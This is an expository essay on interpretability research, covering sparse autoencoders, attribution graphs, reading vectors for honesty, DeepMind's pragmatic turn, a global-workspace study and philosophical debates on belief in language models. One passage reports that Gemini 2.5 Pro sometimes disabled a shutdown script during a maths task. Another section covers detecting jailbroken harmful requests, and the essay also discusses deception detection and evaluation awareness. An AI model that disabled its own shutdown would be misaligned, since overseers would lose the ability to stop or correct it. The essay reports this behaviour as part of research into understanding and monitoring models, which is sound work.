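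Features interfere with each other when they are present together. If the first and third features are both at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the second feature, which is absent, reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time. Many features of text meet this condition. For example, few sentences mention both baseball and Bach. Superposition also explains why a single neuron can respond to both cats and cars, because its activation is part of many overlapping directions.

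Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of directions d_j, each with a strength f_j that is zero or positive. Training adjusts the directions and the way the strengths depend on x so as to minimise

|x − Σ_j f_j d_j|² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researchers choose λ and the number of directions. They then label each direction after looking at the texts on which it has a high strength.

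The resulting features were much easier to interpret than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported extracting up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers strengthened it, the model began claiming to be the bridge.

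But the features found depend on how many the researchers ask for. A feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of a million features corresponded to eleven more specific features in the dictionary of 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can reveal real distinctions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, split into three. One of these responded specifically to strings that encoded ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought of.

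Feature splitting is a problem for the claim that features are the fundamental units of networks. If features were fundamental, a larger dictionary should eventually stop dividing old features and only add missing ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and found that larger dictionaries contained both new information and finer versions of old features. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and it broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So there may be no single correct list of features. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025.

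### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic combined features into explanations of single answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a replacement model, in which about 30 million features stand in for the neurons. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the next token. They removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand. To check the result, they changed the features in the original model and observed its answers.

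One graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum at about 92, while another works out from 6 and 9 that it ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. This explanation was wrong, and the researchers could tell because they had an account of the algorithm to compare it with.

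Lindsey and colleagues report that, in their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases reveal only a small part of the mechanism. The replacement model also leaves some of each activation unexplained, and the graph includes this part as error. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

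*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* argues that simplified models like these graphs contain abstractions that look like the network's own concepts but often come from the person explaining it. This is a fair description of the labels and the grouping by hand, but the labels also lead to predictions that could fail. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers replaced the features they had labelled "Texas" with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the labels had been badly chosen, the swap would probably not have produced California's capital.

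### Networks with few connections

OpenAI tried to make the networks themselves simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes unrelated features less likely to mix. The researchers removed as much of each model as they could without losing its ability to do a simple task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

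One task was to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in an early layer responds to any quotation mark, and another in the same layer distinguishes single marks from double ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type, and the model then predicts the matching mark.

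This is about as close as anyone has come to explaining a language model's behaviour by its components alone, since the researchers can point to every neuron and connection involved. But the explanation still depends on describing one neuron as detecting quotation marks and another as detecting their type. Without those descriptions, it would be a short list of weights, and readers couldn't tell from it what the circuit would do with a different program. Sparse weights make such concepts easier to find and to check against the components, but they don't make the concepts unnecessary. Models with sparse weights also take much more compute to train and run. Gao and colleagues say that keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge, and the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model has more than ten thousand times that many.

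## The dispute over starting from components or from concepts, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who explained modular addition and the quotation-mark circuit began with a network's weights and looked for concepts that fitted them. Others think this is the wrong order for large models. They begin with a concept they care about, such as honesty, and look for a pattern in the activations that represents it, without asking which neurons or circuits produce that pattern. Both groups describe networks with intermediate-level concepts, but they disagree about how to find those concepts and how much anyone needs to know about the underlying components.

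### Finding a direction for honesty

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the concept-first approach and gave it a basic procedure. They took the idea from a disagreement in neuroscience, where some researchers explain thinking by the connections between individual neurons and others by patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability resembled the first approach, and that the second had better explained complex kinds of thought.

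To find a direction for honesty, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they ask the model to be honest. For a concept such as truthfulness, she shows the model statements and asks how much truthfulness each contains. She records the activations in one layer, usually at the last token, and subtracts the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other. This mostly cancels out what the two share, such as their topic. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the single direction along which these differences vary most. Zou and colleagues call this direction the reading vector, v, and usually needed 5 to 128 examples to find it.

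To measure the concept in a new text, she multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. In an imaginary layer with two neurons, activations h of (2, 1) and a reading vector of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. She can also use v to steer the model, or remove the concept from the layer with

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

In the example, h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues got stronger control by computing a new vector for each input from two contrasting prompts.

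As with any probe, a high score shows only a correlation, so Zou and colleagues describe three further tests. If steering with v changes the behaviour, v has a causal effect. If removing v damages the model's ability, v is necessary for that ability. If the ability returns when researchers remove the whole concept and then restore only v, v is sufficient. Most of their experiments tested correlation and causal effect.

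Their best-known result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions. The usual way to score a multiple-choice version is to see which answer the model finds most probable. Zou and colleagues compared this with asking the model how true each answer was, and with using a reading vector for truthfulness, which they derived from three different sets of examples:

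| Version of LLaMA-2-Chat | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The three sets led to similar accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models are often dishonest, meaning that they knowingly give answers that conflict with their internal concept of truth. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that a model can assign high probability to a misconception because people often repeat it, while also carrying information that it is false. To call this lying, one would have to show that the model was trying to make someone believe the answer. Although the method is described as unsupervised, the researchers used some labelled examples to choose the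 layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

### Weather, psychology and parking spaces

Dan Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Hiscott went further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that more than a decade of research on neurons and circuits had produced almost nothing of use because it rested on a mistaken assumption about what kind of system a neural network is.

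Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study language models through their higher-level properties, as scientists do when other systems grow more complex. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

The analogy is a good argument for having higher-level concepts, but a weaker one for starting with them. Unlike meteorologists, who can't measure every molecule, AI researchers can record every activation in a model. Physicists can explain why temperature, pressure and wind are enough for a forecast, and forecasting programs use the laws of fluid motion to calculate how these change. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that honesty and harmfulness are the right variables for forecasting a language model's behaviour. Psychologists have sometimes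 needed evidence from the brain to choose between their own concepts, as in the study of whether people categorise things using prototypes or remembered examples.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people can't fully explain even their own decisions. A driver usually can't say why she picked one parking space over the next, because many small influences she never noticed contributed to the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could spell out the reasoning of a similarly complex model. But a driver's failure to explain herself doesn't show that an observer with better access would fail too. Anthropic's researchers found out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, even though the model's own account was wrong.

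### Compression and edge cases

The argument from compression is more serious. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but researchers want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

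Any programmer could replace the network that adds modulo 113 with a far shorter program. A language model also stores more facts and habits than a paragraph could contain. But an explanation of one answer doesn't have to reproduce the model. "It found the state that contains Dallas, then that state's capital" leaves out everything the model stores about other states, and the omission doesn't make the explanation worse. A full explanation could also be long and still useful, since engineers maintain programs of millions of lines by reading the parts they need.

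The same argument applies to high-level concepts. The 13-billion-parameter model in the TruthfulQA experiment takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A reading vector for one of its layers has 5,120 entries and takes up about 10 kilobytes, roughly 2.5 million times less, and it reduces honesty to a single score. If a circuit leaves out too much of the model to explain it, so does a reading vector. Hendrycks and Hiscott can answer that they offered reading vectors only as a means of monitoring and control, not as a complete explanation. The argument then counts against anyone who hopes for an explanation that is both complete and short, whichever level they start from.

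They worry that compression keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, and that many of the risks lie in those exceptions. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that trying to explain something leads learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

The problem of unusual cases also counts against concepts, perhaps more heavily. A reading vector for deception doesn't show when a model might deceive someone without activating it. A detailed mechanism sometimes does show where the exceptions are, as the Pizza algorithm does for modular addition. For the argument to count only against circuits, Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to show that high-level directions work better in unusual cases.

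### The track record

Their evidence of failure covers five lines of research. Pictures meant to show what a neuron responds to were often strange and hard to interpret, and many neurons were polysemantic. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and a quite different kind in another. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, and the components performed worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. The fifth line of research is sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few labelled directions.

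Some of this evidence does not bear on the choice between components and concepts. Saliency maps identify parts of the input and make no claim about circuits, and Zou and colleagues list them separately from mechanistic interpretability. The BERT result shows that labelling a pattern from a single dataset can mislead, but a reading vector can be mislabelled in the same way. The list also omits the successes with curve detectors and modular addition. However, those successes concern small networks or small parts of larger ones, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly asking whether the research has made any AI system safer. The sparse autoencoder results are their best evidence on that question, because they come from researchers who had hoped for the opposite.

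### A contest over harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They wanted to detect these requests even when they came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop a model from refusing.

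The researchers compared two kinds of detector for harmful requests. One was an ordinary linear probe on all the activations in a layer. This is a concept-first method, since someone has to choose the concept and label examples of harmful and harmless requests. The other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder, which had found them without being given a concept to look for. The researchers expected these features to correspond to concepts the model uses, so they expected a detector built from a few of them to ignore accidental patterns and cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

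To check this, they trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. They measured how often a detector scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

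The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored only about 0.001 lower than the first probe on the training prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

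Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the features did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simpler concepts, or it may, and the autoencoder missed some of them. Either way, researchers who knew what they were looking for did better by looking for it directly. The result also partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on edge cases, since the concept-first probe handled new jailbreaks better than the features did. But the test was too small to show that the probe handles rare cases. If one prompt in 10,000 were of a kind that fooled it, a test of 3,850 prompts would have about a 68% chance of including none.

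Sparse autoencoders did help in one respect, by exposing flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and similar accidents before training the final detectors. Otherwise, the linear probe would probably have learned some of these differences. Someone who starts with a concept can find a direction that separates the examples and still be wrong about what it represents, as the company in the invented example was when it mistook a response to exam layout for a refusal to help with fraud.

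Other methods might have caught the question marks too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without autoencoders were about as good at revealing accidental patterns and poor-quality data. After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but still expected the technique to help when researchers had no idea what was causing a model's behaviour.

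### Amodei's bet

The following month, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same years of research. Anthropic had invested heavily in features and circuits. He compared the aim to a brain scan that would detect a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He bet that such an "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years and said Anthropic was aiming to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

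Amodei argues for looking inside models mainly because behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. As evidence of progress, he cites the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and circuits such as the one that links Dallas to Austin. He admits that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case researchers had found about 3% of them. He also admits that a list of concepts wouldn't by itself make anyone safer.

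To show that interpretability has practical value, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is better evidence than a count of features because the investigators didn't know the answer beforehand. But he doesn't say how the teams would have done without the tools, the comparison that had gone badly for DeepMind.

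Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan supports their side, because it shows blood flow in regions of the brain and doesn't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. They are right that Amodei's scan would need concepts as well as circuits, since whoever builds it has to decide what counts as a tendency to deceive. His argument requires researchers to look inside the model, as a linear probe does, but not to start from its components.

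### Mechanisms at more than one level

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the choice between the two starting points, drawing on a view of mechanisms from the philosophy of biology. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activity produces something, and each part may contain a mechanism of its own. A neuron's firing is one step in an explanation of how an animal moves, but the firing has its own mechanism, which includes channels that let charged particles through the neuron's membrane. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. On this view, researchers can look for mechanisms among neurons, features or larger units, so Williams and colleagues dismiss the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

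This answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about the field's assumptions but not their complaint about its results. A circuit that takes months to find and fails when the format changes is still a disappointing explanation, whatever its level.

Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Feature splitting, as with the San Francisco feature, is a defect only if there is a single correct list of features, though many researchers treat it as a defect. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose the autoencoder size that suits their task. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models with different purposes. They would judge a division into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

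Pluralism works well for the San Francisco features, because the broad feature and the narrow ones can all be accurate. It doesn't reconcile the rival interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR circuits, because those conflict with each other and a researcher still has to choose between them.

Williams and colleagues also see studying behaviour as compatible with studying mechanisms. Patterns of error can show which algorithm a system uses, and biologists usually describe what a system does before they look for the parts responsible. The philosophers Kästner and Crook, whom they cite, argued in 2024 that explaining isolated parts one at a time doesn't show how a trained system works as a whole. They proposed that AI researchers coordinate several methods of discovery, as life scientists do, and revise their hypotheses as results come in. The DeepMind experiment was a partial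 example of this approach, since the researchers used an autoencoder to find a fault in the data and a linear probe for detection.

People may not be able to understand what researchers find inside trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think these networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, but argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if humans can understand those explanations. They call the conjecture that humans can do so the principle of explanatory optimism. Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly write that it is only an assumption that models reason by processes humans can grasp.

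The evidence is mixed. Researchers took years to explain the networks that perform multiplication, so a failure to understand a network may be temporary. But Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts. Defenders of the optimistic conjecture can always attribute such failures to concepts that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it hard to refute. Researchers who start from a concept depend less on the conjecture, because they need to understand only one direction for a particular purpose, not the rest of the model.

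### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team described a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI. They measured progress by "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. They also recommended starting with the simplest method that might work, including prompting, and using more complicated ones only when simpler ones failed.

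One of their reasons was disappointment. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but couldn't say what reducing the error, which was still substantial, allowed anyone to do. Self-repair made it hard to interpret experiments that removed components. Designing networks to be interpretable had shown some promise, but they saw no sign that it would become cheap enough for the largest models. Models had also become more interesting to study directly, because they now showed behaviour such as evaluation awareness. When Anthropic steered a model against evaluation awareness before releasing it, a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders.

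One of the team's investigations used no internal measurements. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. After reading its written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it couldn't see how to finish the problems and also allow the shutdown. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. This explanation refers to a conflict between two instructions, which is neither a component of the network nor a record of its outputs, and it correctly predicted the effect of the added sentence. It doesn't show how the network weighed the instructions, but the researchers didn't need to know that to correct the behaviour.

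Google DeepMind still describes ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says it should continue, but wants researchers to judge it by what it makes possible, as they would any other method. The team also advises anyone exploring out of curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and to extend it at most once if no useful test has emerged.

A supporter of the ambitious aim could object that this rule would have ended the work on modular multiplication long before it succeeded. The DeepMind team could reply that nobody's safety depended on modular multiplication. A harder problem for the team is that a method can pass a proxy task for reasons that won't carry over to later models. They acknowledge this with the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions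 but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. Understanding how the detector and the model work is one way to discover this weakness before the detector fails.

The DeepMind team also reports a milder disagreement with Jack Lindsey, who leads a group at Anthropic. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a project's final result but not for guiding the project. His group prefers to pick an interesting behaviour and try many kinds of probing and steering until they understand it. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this, and attributes part of that success to the group's early access to new models.

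### A theory of consciousness tested on activations

Anthropic's later study of a "global workspace" combined the two approaches. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace from which the other processes can read it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a plan to go shopping, which people can describe and deliberately use, unlike the processing that adjusts their posture. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether anything in Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a role similar to the workspace, but took no position on whether the model has experiences.

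They looked for representations with one property of conscious information, which is that people can report it, and then tested whether the same representations had others. To find them, they developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. If h is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text, a small change in h leads to changes in the final layer at that position and at later ones. The researchers calculated how large these changes would be and averaged them over many positions and a thousand texts:

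J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying the activations by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to use now or later. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to talk about, not just what it is about to write in one text.

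In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

Gurnee and colleagues note that this success follows partly from their method, which defined the directions by their effect on what the model writes. They therefore took a broader representation of each concept, recorded when the model was about to discuss it, and split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the remainder with equal strength. When the researchers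 also stopped later layers from copying the concept back into the lens directions, the success rate for the remainder fell to zero.

They then tested properties that the definition didn't guarantee. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in its output. In another test, they gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the strongest lens directions left most basic abilities intact but worsened performance on tasks that required flexible reasoning.

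The Spanish experiment is the best evidence that the concept of a workspace adds something. The exchange affected the model's deliberate uses of information about the passage's language but not its automatic ones. Someone who knew only that the model represents the language would expect the exchange to affect every use. The researchers needed the workspace concept, which comes from neuroscience, to know to test the two kinds of use separately, and detailed calculations on the network to run the test. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they didn't have to write example prompts for every concept, because the lens provides a direction for each token.

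This also limits the tool, since many concepts have no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens gives an approximate and incomplete picture of whatever workspace the model has. Its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

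The resemblance to the brain is also incomplete. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark but list several differences. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and entirely or not at all. They suggested showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the lens directions switch on abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues later found that ambiguous evidence does give way to a single interpretation in later layers, which partly addresses the question. A person's workspace also holds three or four items, whereas about 25 lens directions can be active at once, although these seem to represent only about six separate ideas. The brain sustains a thought through loops between its regions, which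 a language model lacks while it processes a single token.

In the same collection, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and his colleagues raise a more basic doubt. In the usual version of the theory, the workspace connects specialised modules that otherwise work separately, and the study found no clear evidence of such modules in the model. Without them, it is uncertain what the information would be broadcast to. Even without modules, the experiments would show that a small set of representations controls what the model can report and reason with. Calling that set a workspace would describe some of what it does, without implying that the model is organised like a brain.

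## Predicting language models from beliefs and desires, 2023 to 2026

Belief and desire, unlike a workspace, are concepts that people use every day to predict one another without knowing anything about brains. If a colleague wants to catch the 6:15 train and believes it will leave on time, we can predict that she will leave the office by six. Philosophers disagree about whether being predictable in this way is enough for having beliefs, and they now debate the same question about language models.

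### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett defended predicting a system's behaviour from its beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on a device working as designed. An engineer could predict a chess program's next move from its voltages or its code, but the program's opponents usually assume that it wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger.

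*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's 1981 remark that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well from beliefs and desires is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Dennett answered the objection that such beliefs exist only in the predictor's mind by arguing that patterns in data are objective. He had a program print rows of dots, ten black and then ten white, with random errors at different rates. Each picture had 900 dots, so listing them all takes 900 bits. A shorter description gives the rule and then lists the errors. The best code for the errors takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong, 420 if 10% are, and 730 if 25% are. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, and no pattern is left. As the website Geometry Matters summarises his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

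Dennett's other main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Five cells in a certain arrangement form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who spots a glider can predict that it will be 25 cells away after 100 steps, without calculating the state of any cell. That prediction is wrong if the glider hits something, so only the cell-by-cell calculation is always right. Dennett thought beliefs were real in the same sense. People who attribute beliefs to others make some errors, but they predict behaviour far better than chance, and with far less work than tracking every neuron.

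The Game of Life resembles a neural network in one important way, since anyone can calculate exactly what it will do next. Dennett had earlier considered what someone who did all the calculations would miss, by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. When a stockbroker places an order, the Martians foresee each movement of her fingers. But they don't see that she could have ordered by phone instead, with different movements and the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that they would miss something objective. This is the explanatory claim again, and the reply to Putnam's peg applies here too, since the Martians could work out the alternatives.

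A higher-level description may also have to do more than be shorter than the full list to be a good one. Wallace (2024) applied Dennett's idea to physics, where the same matter can be described as particles at one scale and as a continuous substance at another. He found that real patterns explain part of the relation between the two descriptions, and looked for the rest in their mathematical structure.

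### Interpretationism about language models

Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism. In a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, which says that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This definition does not require finding anything in the network that corresponds to a belief.

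Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give one reason to take interpretationism seriously. A language model can invent a name for something new and go on using the name to refer to it. This is a puzzle for people who regard language models as a technology for passing on what humans have written, like a printing press. They can say that a new sentence inherits its meaning from the human sentences behind it, but no human text gave the invented name its reference. The puzzle would disappear if the model intended to refer to the thing, and interpretationists can say that it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures could have beliefs and intentions, and wouldn't need consciousness or intelligence to have them.

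Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist would question the second claim, because on that view an intention requires only the right pattern of behaviour.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by describing language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define belief, but only as a stipulation, without claiming that this is what belief really is. One can then say that the model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare and leave open whether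 it believes anything. This is enough for asking whether the concept helps to explain behaviour, because a pattern's usefulness does not depend on whether it is called belief or quasi-belief.

### The lookup table

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He claimed that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example was a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the same exchange and prints the next remark. It could converse sensibly on any subject for an hour just by looking up entries.

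Nobody could build this machine. With only ten sensible remarks at each of a hundred turns, it would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument only needs the machine to be possible, because he is attacking a definition, and a definition has to hold for merely possible cases too. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour is enough to show this, without appealing to its inner processes. The machine only repeats what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him.

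No language model is a table of this kind, since even trillions of weights couldn't store the entries. But a model could rely on many narrow shortcuts, each producing the right answer to one sort of question. The invented model that refuses fraud requests when they look like an exam has at least one such shortcut, so Block's objection applies to language models in a milder form. When we explain a dozen answers by a single belief, the answers may have a common cause inside the model or a dozen separate ones, and an observer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell which. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

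A cruder objection is that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do that. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

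### Sixteen answers from one number

Interpretationists need evidence that beliefs predict what language models do, and until recently they had mostly examples. Smolin and Wilder devised a systematic test, giving nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a profile of a real patient from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, the models read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they read descriptions of social science experiments and had to judge which of two conditions would lead to the higher average result.

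For each case, the researchers put sixteen separate prompts to the model. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, which the researchers presented in three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
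- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not.

These are the same problem. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The researchers used four such thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%.

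They then supposed that behind all sixteen answers on a case lay one number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The model's numerical estimates should average z. For each yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes depends on z through

logit Pr(yes) = a + b logit(z), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Each type of decision has its own a and b, which the researchers estimated from the training cases, and b must be positive. Suppose that for the final vote in Werewolf a = −1 and b = 2, and that we estimate z = 0.8 from the model's other answers about a player. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the right-hand side is −1 + 2 × 1.39, or about 1.77. Converting this back into a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.77), or about 0.85, so we should expect the model to vote against this player about 85% of the time. At z = 0.5 it would do so about 27% of the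 time, and at about z = 0.62 it would be equally likely to vote either way.

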